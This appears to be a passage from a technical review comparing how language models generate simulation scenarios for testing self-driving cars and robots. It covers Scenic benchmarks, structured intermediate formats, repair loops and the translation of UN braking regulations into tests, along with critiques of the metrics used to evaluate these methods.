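Bauerfeind and colleagues then asked 11 people with research experience in the automotive field to rate the scenarios. Seven had worked with CARLA and five had used Scenic. For each of the 30 descriptions, the raters saw the reference simulation and its code, then a video and the code of each simulation that the models had successfully generated. The generated simulations came from five models, each given the prompt that had worked best for it in a preliminary evaluation.

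GPT-4o scored highest of the models, with 52.8 out of 100. The reference scenarios scored 93.8, so strict rating alone does not explain GPT-4o's low score. Qwen2.5Coder with 14 billion parameters, which runs on a single good graphics card, reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score and outscored Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Scores fell steeply with difficulty. Together, the five models earned 337 of 500 possible points on the easy cases, 235.5 on the medium ones and 120.1 on the hard ones. The longest programs describe the most elaborate behaviour, which is presumably where engineers most want help.

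Much of GPT-4o's shortfall seems to come from scripts that never ran. It produced 20 simulations for the 30 descriptions. If each missing simulation counted as zero, those 20 averaged about 79, not far below the references, though they were probably also the easier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a more extreme case, with only 11 simulations, mostly high-quality static scenes. The smallest Qwen model in the study produced 21, but many left out key elements of the description or added things that weren't in it.

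### Correlations from five models

The expert ratings let the team check which automatic measures agree with them. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order. The "models" columns below compare each model's average score with its overall expert rating. The "single files" columns compare scores script by script.

| Measure | Models, Pearson | Models, Spearman | Single files, Pearson | Single files, Spearman |
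|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| ChrF | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| EDIT-COMP | 0.81 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Compilation rate | 0.77 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Generation rate | 0.54 | 0.30 | – | – |

The generation rate matched the experts' judgments least. This is troubling because whether a simulation appears is the easiest result to check and the most natural to advertise.

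The model-level correlations rest on five data points. A rough 95% confidence interval for edit similarity's 0.85 runs from about −0.15 to 0.99, and for the generation rate's 0.54 from about −0.66 to 0.96. With five models, a Spearman correlation of 0.9 means that the measure's ranking differs from the experts' by one swap of neighbours, and 0.8 means two such swaps. EDIT-COMP therefore ranks the models better than edit similarity by a single swap, and the team had tried several combinations before recommending it. Bauerfeind and colleagues report that edit similarity beats BLEU, CrystalBLEU and the generation rate at the 5% significance level. With so few models and so many comparisons, I would not rely on that result.

 

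The case against the generation rate doesn't need the correlation anyway, since the small Qwen model's perfect record makes the same point.

The correlations for single files are weak, though they come from many more data points. ChrF has the highest, at 0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in expert ratings. Engineers therefore can't rely on any of the text measures to judge whether a particular script is good. For this reason, Bauerfeind and colleagues advise against automatic evaluation on small datasets, and they add that their own set of 30 cases would benefit from expansion.

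The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. With retrieved examples and no documentation, GPT-5 had higher compilation and generation rates than GPT-4o and a slightly higher ChrF score. But its edit similarity was lower, 0.55 against 0.66, which put it behind GPT-4o on EDIT-COMP. In the overall ranking, which uses each model's best prompt, GPT-5 finished tenth of 13, below Qwen models that are probably much smaller. GPT-5 may have written more code or longer comments than the references contain. The experts didn't rate GPT-5, so it's unclear whether its scenarios were worse.

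This problem arises because each description has only one reference. Many different programs can be right for "a pedestrian suddenly crosses the street", but a text measure gives full marks only to the one that matches the reference. The reference may not even be the best program. In one test case, where the ego vehicle has to pass three slow cars, the team judged a simulation from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to be more faithful than the reference. The program with the parked car also has a flaw. It places the pedestrian three metres beyond the car but does not require the car to block the ego vehicle's view, so the person may be visible from the start. Annotating what has to happen in the run, as AURORA does for drones and ground vehicles, removes the need for a reference program.

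### A harder set of descriptions

In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) came closest to a rerun with newer models. They collected 123 scenario descriptions: 24 from the CARLA Leaderboard driving competition, 47 from US crash and pre-crash data, and 52 from United Nations vehicle regulations. They dropped text similarity because they considered it unsuitable for executable code. Instead, a human evaluator compared each working scenario with its description layer by layer, covering the road, signs and signals, temporary changes such as construction zones, objects, and the environment.

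Gao and colleagues' own system splits a description into components such as the road layout, the ego vehicle and the other actors. It writes the code for one component at a time, with the code from earlier steps in the prompt. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 76.42% of the programs ran in the simulator. They call this "compilation success", but it is stricter than NL2Scenic's compilation rate, which needs only a parser.

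They also tested NL2Scenic's method with the same model on the same descriptions, and only 16.26% of the generated programs ran. GPT-4o had a generation rate of 70% on NL2Scenic's own test cases, but the two results are hard to compare. The new descriptions are more complex, the measure is stricter, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already done badly in the original study, and a competitor did the rerun. Still, a drop this large would be expected if retrieval had helped in the original study because some stored examples closely resembled the test cases.

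Examples were still essential. When Gemini 3 Flash was given only the description, none of its 123 programs ran. Adding syntax rules to the prompt raised the share that ran to 12.20%. Fixed examples raised it to 47.15%, retrieved code to 60.10%, and step-by-step reasoning to the final 76.42%. Adding retrieved documentation as well lowered it to 56.90%.

The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about open models. Bauerfeind and colleagues consider mid-sized ones a workable alternative to commercial models, but Gao and colleagues tested five with 20 to 30 billion parameters and found that even the best produced scenarios that ran only 1.62% of the time. The long, many-part prompts may explain this, since documentation and reasoning steps had also hurt every open model in the earlier study. A fair test would give these models short prompts with retrieved examples on the new descriptions,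 but neither team ran one.

Newer models have since replaced all the ones in both benchmarks, so the success rates are best read as a record of older models. Coding agents can also now look up the documentation, run the compiler and fix their mistakes before anyone sees the script. *ARISE* (2026) similarly tests each Scenic script in the simulator and returns the diagnostics to the model. Another way around the scarcity of Scenic examples is to have the model write a simpler intermediate format. Either approach should produce more scripts that run, which makes it more important to know what happens in the resulting simulations.

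Gao and colleagues multiply the share of programs that ran, 76.42%, by those programs' average layer score, 76.12%, to get an overall accuracy of 58.17%. This isn't the share of correct scenarios, because a program can earn credit for its road and weather even if its actors do the wrong thing. Among the programs that ran, the environment scored 96% and the road 91%, but moving objects only 58%. Moving objects scored 33% in the rerun of NL2Scenic's method and 8% for ChatScene. If the same pattern held for the delivery robot, a generated test would have the right street and weather, but the pedestrian might be missing or walk the wrong way.

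## Comparisons of direct code generation with structured intermediate formats

The benchmarks above asked models for complete Scenic programs, and the models did worst on the moving actors. A pipeline can reduce the model's work by having it write an intermediate format that ordinary software then converts. Several studies comparing such designs on the same task show fairly clearly that a language model shouldn't write the most verbose formats directly. The evidence that structured formats also make scenarios more faithful is weaker.

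### Four ways to divide the work

For the requirement about the delivery robot and the parked van, *direct code* generation means that the model writes the file that the simulator loads. It has to choose coordinates for the van, find a spot behind it that the robot can't see, write the trigger, and get every tag or function name right.

If a repair loop is added, error messages will reveal that the generated code uses a van model that doesn't exist. The loop won't fix a pedestrian wrongly placed in full view, because that mistake doesn't produce an error.

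With a *schema*, the model only fills in a fixed set of fields. For the van, an invented schema might look like this:

```
robot:      {speed: 1.5}
van:        {parked: right_kerb, distance_ahead: 12}
pedestrian: {hidden_by: van, speed: 1.2, starts_when_robot_within: 4}
```

The converter calculates where the pedestrian must stand for the van to hide them, so the model can't get that position wrong. A checker can also reject the file if `hidden_by` names an object that isn't in it. But if the model writes 40 metres instead of 4, the file still passes the check, and the pedestrian walks out long before the robot arrives.

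The fourth design replaces the fixed fields with a small language, which has a grammar for combining events, and a compiler. *Agentic Generation of OpenX Files from Natural Language Descriptions* (Vargas Rivero, Bock and Menken, 2025) uses stiEF, an existing language for driving scenarios. The stiEF grammar constrains what the model writes, and the model revises its output in response to a parser's messages until the syntax is correct. An optional second agent does a basic check of the meaning. Conventional software then translates the result into OpenSCENARIO and OpenDRIVE, the companion format for road networks. This step can't introduce a language model's errors, though the software can have bugs.

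Some systems combine the two designs. In Chat2Scenic, by Gao and colleagues, the model first fills in a schema of a Scenic program's building blocks, and the user can correct this interpretation in a chat before the model writes code. Talk2Traffic, another driving system, uses an intermediate file in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. Bauerfeind and colleagues cite its reported execution success of 89%, against 15% for a model prompted without examples. But *ARISE* points out that the measure isn't clearly defined and the source code isn't available, so the gap is hard to interpret.

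### Six modes on forty accident reports

Jelačić, Gu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for driving in *HASCO*. They collected 40 accident reports in eight languages from news sites, legal blogs and police logs, and had the same small model, GPT-5-mini, turn each into an OpenSCENARIO XML file. They also kept the same component for looking up the location and downloading a real road map, and the same one for finding the vehicles' dimensions.

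The model produced the scenario by one of three routes:

- On the direct route, it wrote the XML itself. The team's simulator, esmini, tried to load the file and returned its error log for correction.
- On the Python route, it wrote a script for a library that generates OpenSCENARIO files. A failed script went back to the model with its error message.
- On the ontology route, it filled in a structured description based on an ontology, a formal vocabulary for a subject. The description lists the actors, where each starts, and timed events with a short prose summary of each. A checker made sure, for instance, that every actor in an event also appeared in the list of actors. A compiler then wrote the XML.

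Each route ran with and without a "judge", a second use of the language model that compared the result with the report. This gives six modes. The table shows the percentage of reports for which each mode produced an executable file, then how many of the 40 results fell into each grade of fidelity.

| Mode | Executable | Syntax failure | Wrong event | Draft | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
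| Direct | 5% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, with judge | 7.5% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python | 80% | 9 | 11 | 17 | 3 |
| Python, with judge | 90% | 6 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Ontology | 92.5% | 3 | 22 | 7 | 8 |
| Ontology, with judge | 95% | 3 | 14 | 14 | 9 |

"Wrong event" means that the scenario ran but the crash was missing or fundamentally different. A "draft" has the right crash but has defects such as jerky movement or the wrong type of vehicle, and "production" needs little or no editing. The two or three directly generated files that ran showed only an empty road, so the team graded them as failures too. In three of the other four modes, the two measures disagree by one or two reports. For example, 90% of 40 is 36, but only 34 of the Python results with the judge received a grade above the lowest.

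Writing the XML directly worked poorly for this model. It left out closing tags, referred to vehicle catalogues that didn't exist, and used conditions that esmini rejected. A single OpenSCENARIO manoeuvre needs matching values in several nested blocks, and Jelačić and colleagues report that the model often failed to keep these consistent. The direct route already had a repair loop, so error messages alone were not enough to fix these problems.

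The ranking of the other two routes depends on the measure. The ontology route produced more files that ran, but the Python route produced more usable scenarios, counting both drafts and production quality: 20 against 15 without the judge, and 25 against 23 with it. The difference with the judge is far too small to rank them, especially since the team ran each mode only once and the model's output varies. The routes differed more in silent failures. Without the judge, 22 of the 37 ontology scenarios that ran had the wrong event, compared with 11 of 31 for Python.

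One possible cause is the compiler, which searches the prose summary of each event for keywords and sets the actor's speed to zero if it finds "stop", "stationary" or "halt". Given the summary "truck fails to stop", this rule would presumably halt the truck. Words such as "collision" and "impact" also make the actor stop, but whether two vehicles collide depends on the positions and times the model generated earlier.

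The prompts also differed. The Python prompt included instructions to script the approach, impact and aftermath so that contact always occurs, and to match the vehicles' headings to the type of crash. The ontology prompt had no such instructions. Some of the difference in fidelity may therefore come from the wording of the prompts, which would be easy to test by adding those instructions to the ontology prompt.

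### What the judge added

HASCO's judge works from a list of events that software extracts from the finished file, such as a lane change five seconds in. If the list doesn't match the accident report, the judge writes a criticism and the model tries again. Unlike an ordinary repair loop, this can catch a scenario in which nothing moves. But the list includes only the events the file schedules, so it may match the report even if two cars that should collide miss each other by a metre.

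On the ontology route, the judge cut the number of wrong events from 22 to 14. On the Python route, it mainly improved polish, raising the number of production-quality scenarios from 3 to 12. These gains are probably real but perhaps smaller than they look, because the judge helped to grade the fidelity of scenarios that had been revised until it accepted them.

The judge raised token use by a factor of 2.5 and the average time per scenario from 60 to 180 seconds. Jelačić and colleagues therefore recommend the ontology route without the judge for large-scale generation. A weakness in their reasoning is that their average quality score gives one point to a scenario with the wrong event, compared with two for a draft and three for a production scenario. The ontology route scores 1.50 and Python 1.35, largely because the ontology route's 22 wrong events add 22 points to its total. A scenario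 with the wrong event is useless to someone building a test suite, and may be worse than a file that fails to load. Python does better than the ontology route when only usable scenarios are counted.

The example that the team published in full also raises doubts about the grades. A German news report describes a cyclist in Berlin who swerved around a delivery van parked in the bike lane and was apparently hit by a lorry coming from behind. The ontology route with the judge produced a scene in which the cyclist hits the parked van while the lorry moves up alongside. This scene received the top grade despite showing a different accident. The Python scenes, in which the cyclist also hits the van, were marked as drafts. The team criticized them for inventing a van "absent from the source narrative", although the report's headline mentions the van. One example can't show how common such mistakes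 are, but the counts of drafts and production scenarios are best treated as rough.

### Repairing Scenic scripts

*ARISE*, which also generates driving scenarios, separates the effect of the repair loop more cleanly than HASCO, whose loops ran together with its other components. It builds on ChatScene and its library of Scenic snippets. ARISE compiles each script and then runs it in CARLA, with up to 15 attempts to place the actors. If either step fails, GPT-4o receives the original description, the latest script and the error messages, and writes a new version. This can repeat up to ten times.

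The experiments covered 40 descriptions, usually with 50 runs of each. These are the percentages of scripts that ran without error, with the same temperature setting (which controls how random the model's choices are) in all four cases:

| Pipeline | First draft only | With repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 1.4% | 20.5% |
| ARISE | 11.8% | 65.9% |

A lower temperature raised the last figure to 78.0%. Repairs that succeeded took 2.4 rounds on average at that setting.

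The loop helped ARISE's drafts much more than ChatScene's. ARISE had corrected ChatScene's snippets to the current version of Scenic, added new ones for cases such as motorways and bicycles, and extracted more details from the description. Error messages seem most useful when the draft is already close to working and the prompt contains correct code to copy. Even so, only 42% of lane-change scripts ran in the best configuration, compared with 96% of those for an obstacle on a straight road.

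A repair loop can also make a scenario less faithful. If the simulator cannot place a pedestrian because a van is in the way, moving the pedestrian into the open removes the error but defeats the purpose of the test. ARISE reduces this risk by including the original description in every repair prompt. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the text of the scripts, without access to the simulations, on seven aspects of the description, such as weather, behaviour and starting position. GPT-4o's scripts averaged 88% at the lower temperature. Comparing each script's scores before and after repair would show whether the repairs had changed the scenario.

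### Leaving the map and the motion to other software

*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) places the tightest restrictions on what the language model writes. It tests motion planners, the software components that choose a self-driving car's path. A user might ask for a "Munich intersection with light traffic, focus on a turning truck", which the model converts into five fields: location, road types, traffic density, number of vehicles of each type, and duration.

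A separate program downloads the roads from OpenStreetMap, another converts them, and the traffic simulator SUMO adds vehicles that follow one another and change lanes by SUMO's own rules. The language model then picks the ego vehicle by type or by position in the list, or takes the first car.

This division prevents three kinds of error. The model can't create a disconnected lane, because only the converter writes lanes. It can't give a car an impossible path, because only SUMO writes paths. It can't refer to a part of the map that doesn't exist, because the map comes from the download.

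The PlannerForge team compared its tool for editing existing scenarios with an older one in which the model writes the vehicles' new coordinates itself. Both started from the same 200 scenarios. All 200 of the older tool's results ran in the planner, but only 31% were physically possible, so checking only that they ran would have missed a serious problem. Each of PlannerForge's four kinds of edit produced physically possible results 94.8% to 100% of the time. The tools made different edits, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

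From 200 requests for new scenarios, PlannerForge produced 193 that ran, compared with 144 for Scenario Factory 2.0, an older rule-based tool that received only the city's name. This comparison shows what a language model adds to rules, but it doesn't test how much the model should write.

#### When a default hides a misreading

Each of the five fields has a default value, which PlannerForge inserts if the model omits the field or writes an invalid value. Suppose a user asks for gridlock and the model writes "extreme", when the schema allows only low, medium or high. PlannerForge replaces "extreme" with the default, the scenario runs, and the planner is tested in traffic the user didn't request. Without a default, the invalid value would have stopped the process and someone would have noticed the error.

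Gao and colleagues write that the schema check catches mistakes such as a misread location or the wrong traffic density, and that the system then applies a default or reports an error. But the check can only catch values the schema forbids. If the model outputs "low" when the user asked for heavy traffic, or picks the wrong one of two towns with the same name, the value is valid and passes the check.

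Some of the substitutions are deliberate. Of the 200 requests, 42 specified an ego vehicle other than a car, such as a moped, a bicycle or an e-scooter. The planner supports only cars, so the prompt instructs the model to put the requested vehicle into the surrounding traffic and make the first car the ego vehicle. An engineer who asked this system to test a delivery robot might therefore get a valid, runnable test of a car. The benchmark treats this substitution as correct. Similarly, 21 requests specified a duration, but the system fixes it at 20 seconds, and one of the scores apparently measures how well the model keeps to such fixed values.

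A simple remedy would be for the software to refuse to run when a field is invalid, or to mark every value filled in by default so that a reviewer can see it. A request for an unsupported vehicle should probably produce an error message.

### Evidence from ground robots

Most of these comparisons involve cars, but two studies cover robots that move among people. In *Towards Automated Scenario Testing of Social Navigation Algorithms*, Marpally, Goyal and Soh generate encounters for indoor robots, such as a robot startling a person at a blind corner in a warehouse.

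The user first marks places on a map of the building and connects them into a network. GPT-4o writes a description of the encounter, then chooses each person's route as a sequence of marked places. Software checks that consecutive places are connected and, if they aren't, reports the faulty step to the model. Separately, the model writes each person's behaviour as a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of conditions and actions. For example, a tree might make a person stand still while the robot blocks the way.

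The team compared the full pipeline with a plain prompt that asked for the description, routes and behaviour trees all at once. Across five runs of each of three encounters, 86% of the pipeline's routes were valid, against 26% for the plain prompt. For behaviour trees, the figures were 86% and 13%. The researchers graded the results themselves and 15 runs is a small sample, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

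It's less clear what caused the improvements. The plain prompt also asked for routes and behaviour trees, so both methods used structured formats. The full pipeline added separate steps, error checks, tutorials and many worked examples. Since examples made the biggest difference in the Scenic benchmark, they may account for much of the improvement here too.

#### Newer models and a declarative format

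*IR-SIM* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test with current models. IR-SIM is a two-dimensional simulator for ground robots. A YAML file describes the scene, including the robots, obstacles, sensors and people. The file also names built-in behaviours, such as avoiding others on the way to a goal, and the simulator supplies the code for them. A short Python script runs the scene.

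The team wrote 13 detailed briefs, including a warehouse with patrolling robots and a plaza with 16 pedestrians. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each brief three times in IR-SIM and in two simulators that rely mainly on Python code, VMAS and PyRoboSim. The models could read the documentation but couldn't run anything or fix their mistakes afterwards. In one condition, the models also had IR-SIM's *skills*, a package of instructions, templates and tested settings.

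A separate program ran each scene and checked it against the brief, including sizes, starting positions, sensors and what happened during the run. A scene was valid if it passed every check. These are the numbers out of 39 attempts:

| Format | Opus 5.5: ran | Opus 5.5: valid | Sonnet 5: ran | Sonnet 5: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-SIM with skills | 39 | 37 | 39 | 37 |
| IR-SIM alone | 35 | 34 | 37 | 24 |
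| VMAS | 38 | 38 | 28 | 25 |
| PyRoboSim | 39 | 35 | 39 | 34 |

The format made little difference for Opus 5.5, the stronger model. It did best in VMAS, where it wrote about 300 lines of Python per scene, but with so few scenes, a difference of one is not meaningful. Four of its five failures in plain IR-SIM came from adding a `name` entry, which the format doesn't allow. In PyRoboSim, it sometimes simulated the scene without using PyRoboSim.

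For Sonnet 5, the skills made a large difference, but the YAML format alone did not. Plain IR-SIM produced 24 valid scenes and VMAS produced 25. Their failures differed: 11 VMAS attempts didn't run and three ran but failed a check, while two plain IR-SIM attempts didn't run and 13 ran but failed a check. A simple format makes it easy to write a file that loads, so more of the remaining mistakes raise no error. HASCO's ontology route had the same problem. Han and colleagues note that a YAML file doesn't show how the built-in behaviours will act once the scene runs, which is the information the skills supply.

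Two features of the study probably inflate the skills' results. Han and colleagues had improved the skills by studying failures on the same families of briefs, so they call the result an upper bound. The checks also required the robots to reach their goals, in many briefs without a collision. In a real test, whether they do so depends on the system under test, so the study measures how well a model can build a working scene with scripted robots.

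The structured format saved effort. With the skills, Opus 5.5 took 98 seconds per scene and cost $0.51, compared with 238 seconds and $1.02 for VMAS. It also wrote 113 lines instead of 316, so a reviewer has much less to read. Five people who wrote the simplest scene by hand took 20 minutes on average, and three of their five scenes were valid.

### The case for direct code

A structured format can express only what its designers included. In PlannerForge's example, the user requests a turning truck, but the five fields can record only that there should be a truck, not that it turns. A separate editing step can change a vehicle's route afterwards. The delivery robot's pedestrian is harder to express, because no field describes a person stepping out from behind something, and the other road users follow recorded or precomputed paths without reacting to the ego vehicle.

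The social-navigation team ran into the same limit. Their simulator's library of behaviours had no way for people and robots to interact, so they had to program new building blocks for the model to use, such as a check for whether the robot is in the way. Someone has to do this each time a requirement needs a behaviour the library lacks. A model that writes code directly could write the missing behaviour itself, which would help because engineers often most want to test unusual cases.

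Direct code gets little credit in any of the benchmarks for handling requests that a structured format cannot express. Han and colleagues chose briefs that IR-SIM, VMAS and PyRoboSim could all express and that needed no special control code. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the requests for which code should have the greatest advantage. A fourth simulator, JaxNav, was used for only six of the 13 briefs because it has no moving obstacles and gives every robot the same radius and sensors. The results would be different if a benchmark counted requests that could not be expressed as failures.

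The other argument is that stronger models need less help. The results for Opus 5.5 support it, and PlannerForge's tests with ten configurations of models from 2025 and 2026 suggest that structure helps weaker ones. With PlannerForge's fullest prompt, 95.0% to 96.5% of the scenarios ran for every model, including open models with 20 to 35 billion parameters. In Chat2Scenic, the best open model of roughly that size reached 1.62% when writing Scenic code. The two tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but filling in PlannerForge's five fields evidently doesn't require a large model.

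Results from outside robot testing are mixed. *LabCompiler* (2026) converts written laboratory protocols into programs for lab equipment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score for producing executable programs rose by 33.9 percentage points when it used a structured representation instead of writing the programs directly. The advantage over the strongest direct method in the study was 12.9 points. Structure therefore still helped a 2026 model considerably, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the direct method used for comparison.

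*Authoring for Living Worlds* (2026) tested a stricter way to generate simulated videos with several actors. GPT-5 wrote its scenarios in stages, with a validation step after each, and none of them ran. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, built its scenarios by calling software tools that rejected any invalid step, and 20 of 25 ran. The other five crashed or stalled in the simulator even though they contained no invalid steps.

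Success rates alone can mislead, because the method with the higher rate can be the one that leaves out what the user asked for. *Mage* (Liu and Tatar, 2026) found that video game code written directly from a description ran 43% of the time, while code written from a structured description ran 14% to 21% of the time. Yet the direct code contained almost none of the required game mechanics, and the structured version recovered most of them. This isn't good evidence that structure improves faithfulness, because the structured descriptions were extracted from the finished games, including the code of the gameplay scripts, and so gave the model most of the answer.

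These studies did not test a strong coding agent that writes the scenario directly, runs it and inspects the result, which is the approach an engineer would now be most likely to try. HASCO returned simulator errors to the model but used a small model, and the IR-SIM study used a strong model but gave it no way to run anything. HASCO's 5% is therefore weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 would perform with OpenSCENARIO XML and a simulator.

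The two approaches can also be combined. IR-SIM lets users write a new behaviour in Python, register it under a name and refer to it in the YAML file. A model could use the structured format for the street, the van and the robot, and write code only for a pedestrian who hesitates at the edge of the van and then steps back. The reviewer would then know which few lines to read most closely.

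## Case studies that start from engineering requirements and regulations

The benchmark descriptions already contain a scene, with a road, some vehicles and what they do. A requirement states what the system must do, and the engineer often has to work out the scene. The most detailed studies of this harder task come from the Technical University of Munich and concern automatic emergency braking in cars. The test rules for this braking are in *UN Regulation No. 152*, in force since 22 January 2020.

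In an early prototype from the Munich group, a person still supplied the scene. Petrovic, Lebioda and colleagues, in *LLM-Driven Testing for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 a text with the ego vehicle's map coordinates, a stationary car 20 metres ahead and a pedestrian's position. The models also turned requirements into formal rules for software to check before the run. In the published case, the only rule was that the car must have at least one camera and one lidar (a laser distance sensor), so the software did not check the ego vehicle's speed of 20 m/s. That is 72 km/h, above the 60 km/h maximum in the regulation's table for cars. One of the regulation's standard test speeds is 20 km/h, so "m/s" may be a mistake.

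### From numbered requirements to a braking test

Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Are requirements really all you need?*, had GPT-4o turn numbered requirements into configuration files for the CARLA simulator. The braking software itself stayed fixed. The model processed three sets of requirements separately:

- The vehicle definition lists the car's sensors, with the position, angle and resolution of each.
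- The starting conditions cover the weather, the road, and where the car and the other actors begin.
- The pass criteria state what the measurements must show, so they serve as the oracle.

The team had extracted the last two sets from the regulation by hand. A merging step combined the three results and made the names consistent, since one set used "ego" for the car and the others used "subject".

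Lebioda and colleagues call a requirement *direct* if it corresponds to a single field, such as a camera's field of view. An *indirect* requirement needs a conversion, for example from frames per second to seconds per frame. An *abstract* requirement needs information from elsewhere. For example, mounting a camera one metre from the front of a car requires the car's length, because the simulator measures from the middle of the car. If the car is 5.5 metres long, the camera should be 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 metres from the middle.

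Starting conditions include many abstract requirements. The model first fills in the fields it can copy. It then writes a Python function that works out where to place the actors, using ready-made tools to search the road map and convert times into distances.

### Test passing rate and Pass@k

The team checked each file with assertions, small automatic checks on its contents. The *test passing rate* is the share of assertions that a file passes, averaged over all attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen files passes every assertion. If c of n generated files are fully correct, the usual formula is

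Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from n. With 5 correct files among 50, Pass@1 is 0.10 and Pass@10 is already 0.69. The assertions examine the configuration, so neither measure depends on what happens when CARLA runs it.

These are the results for GPT-4o. All columns but the last are for prompts with worked examples.

| Output | Test passing rate | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 | Pass@1, no examples |
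|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle definition | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, shuffled | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 | – |
| Start, car-to-car | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Start, car-to-pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pass criteria | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

For car-to-car tests, the Pass@1 of 0.65 is more useful for planning than the Pass@5 of 1.0. A Pass@1 of 0.65 over 20 attempts means that seven files were wrong. Five files picked at random almost always include a correct one, but someone has to identify it. The researchers could do so because they had written assertions for this particular test, which an engineer with a new requirement does not have.

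The 0.80 for vehicle definitions is probably too high an estimate for a new vehicle, because the team added a worked example for each of the two requirements that failed most often and then tested again on the same 33 requirements. In the earlier test, without worked reasoning, no file was fully correct, although the files passed 81% to 86% of the assertions.

### The order of the requirements

The original list of 33 requirements kept the requirements for each camera together. Shuffling the list lowered Pass@1 from 0.80 to 0.10, even though the requirements still described the same vehicle. The test passing rate fell only from 0.99 to 0.89, so a typical file had a few mistakes. Even a few mistakes can make a file unusable for a test engineer, since a camera facing the wrong way may miss the car ahead.

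Longer lists caused similar problems. As the team added more cameras, the model still handled direct requirements well but failed more often on indirect and abstract ones. The test passing rate stayed high when the model sorted the list into groups and processed each group separately, but pass@k barely improved because the model still got abstract requirements wrong too often.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Petrovic and Knoll (2026), in *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, repeat the Munich figures without rerunning the experiment on a newer model, so it's unclear how much of the sensitivity remains. Anyone who builds such a pipeline can easily check for it by shuffling the requirements.

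### Why the pedestrian is harder than the car

In the car-to-car example, the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. It must drive in a straight line for at least two seconds before the test proper begins, and the test proper must begin at least four seconds before impact. That takes 11 + 22 = 33 metres of road. GPT-4o often left out the first 11 metres. It also often left out the distance the car needs to get up to speed, which is missing from the team's published sample function too.

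Suppose the car needs 6 metres to reach 20 km/h. At that speed, it would cover the remaining 27 metres in 4.9 seconds, so the steady approach lasts less than one second instead of the required two. The test no longer meets the regulation, but the run still looks like a car braking behind a stationary one.

The same error can ruin an encounter with a pedestrian. The pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second, and must be level with the middle of the car's front at the point of collision. The model must choose that point on a real road, work back 22 metres along the car's path and 5.6 metres along the pedestrian's, and set a trigger so that both would arrive at the same time. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, a pedestrian who is 0.65 seconds early or late will be level with its edge.

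Getting up to speed evenly over 6 metres delays the car by about 1.1 seconds. If the pedestrian starts at a fixed time, they will be 1.5 metres past the car's centreline when the car arrives, so it will miss them. Triggering the pedestrian based on the car's position would avoid most of this error, if the car is up to speed when it reaches the trigger point.

With an example in the prompt, GPT-4o produced valid Python in 70% of 20 attempts, but none of the files passed every assertion. The team tested only one pedestrian scenario, and zero successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true pass rate as high as about 14%, which would still be too low to be useful. The arithmetic is simple enough for ordinary software, so a schema with a converter might solve this problem without a better model.

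### Language-model-written pass criteria

GPT-4o wrote the pass criteria correctly in all 20 attempts once the prompt contained a worked example. The task had only four requirements: the car travels at 20 km/h when it brakes, the braking demand is at least 5 m/s², the car doesn't hit the lead vehicle, and its final speed is zero. The model expressed each requirement as a measurement, a comparison, and a moment or period marked by predefined events, such as the start of automatic braking.

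Criteria get a perfect score if they satisfy the team's assertions, but they may still make a poor oracle. In the published example, the speed check requires exactly 20 km/h at an event called "reached_target_speed", although the requirement concerns the speed when the car brakes. Depending on how the simulator rounds, this check will either pass almost automatically or fail a car travelling at 19.99 km/h. The regulation allows anything from 18 to 20 km/h, but the list given to the model left out that tolerance.

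The speed check also doesn't distinguish invalid test runs from failures of the braking software. If the car is going too slowly when it brakes, the run is invalid.

The collision check is more worrying. It covers the time from the start of the simulation to the end of automatic braking. If the software never brakes, which is the most important failure for this test to catch, that period never ends, and the verdict depends on how the test program handles that.

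### RegulaRAG: finding the clauses

Lebioda and colleagues started from requirements that people had already extracted. Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Think Inside the Chunk*, automated that extraction with RegulaRAG, which writes test scenarios in English directly from the regulation.

The information needed for one test is spread across the document. The two-second approach is in paragraph 5.2.1.4, while the permitted impact speeds, which depend on the car's load, are in a table that runs over two pages. An unladen car approaching a stationary car at 42 km/h must avoid the collision, but a laden one may hit it at up to 10 km/h. At 60 km/h, either may hit it at up to 35 km/h. A model that mixes up the laden and unladen columns, or misses the second page, will write the wrong pass criterion.

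RegulaRAG works in these steps:

1. Software converts the PDF into text and turns each paragraph number into a heading, which preserves the hierarchy of clauses and gives each one a fixed identifier.
2. It cuts the text into passages and looks for references to other paragraphs. A phrase such as "the following table" counts as a reference to the table that comes next, including any part on the next page.
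3. It follows the references to their end. If a passage refers to paragraph 6.6, which refers to 6.3.2, both become attached to the passage. A limit of 50 items prevents runaway chains.
4. It compares the request with each passage and its attachments together, and picks the closest 30. A passage can therefore match because of a table that it only points to.
5. It removes duplicates, restores the regulation's own order, and gives the result to the language model.

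### The comparison with five other systems

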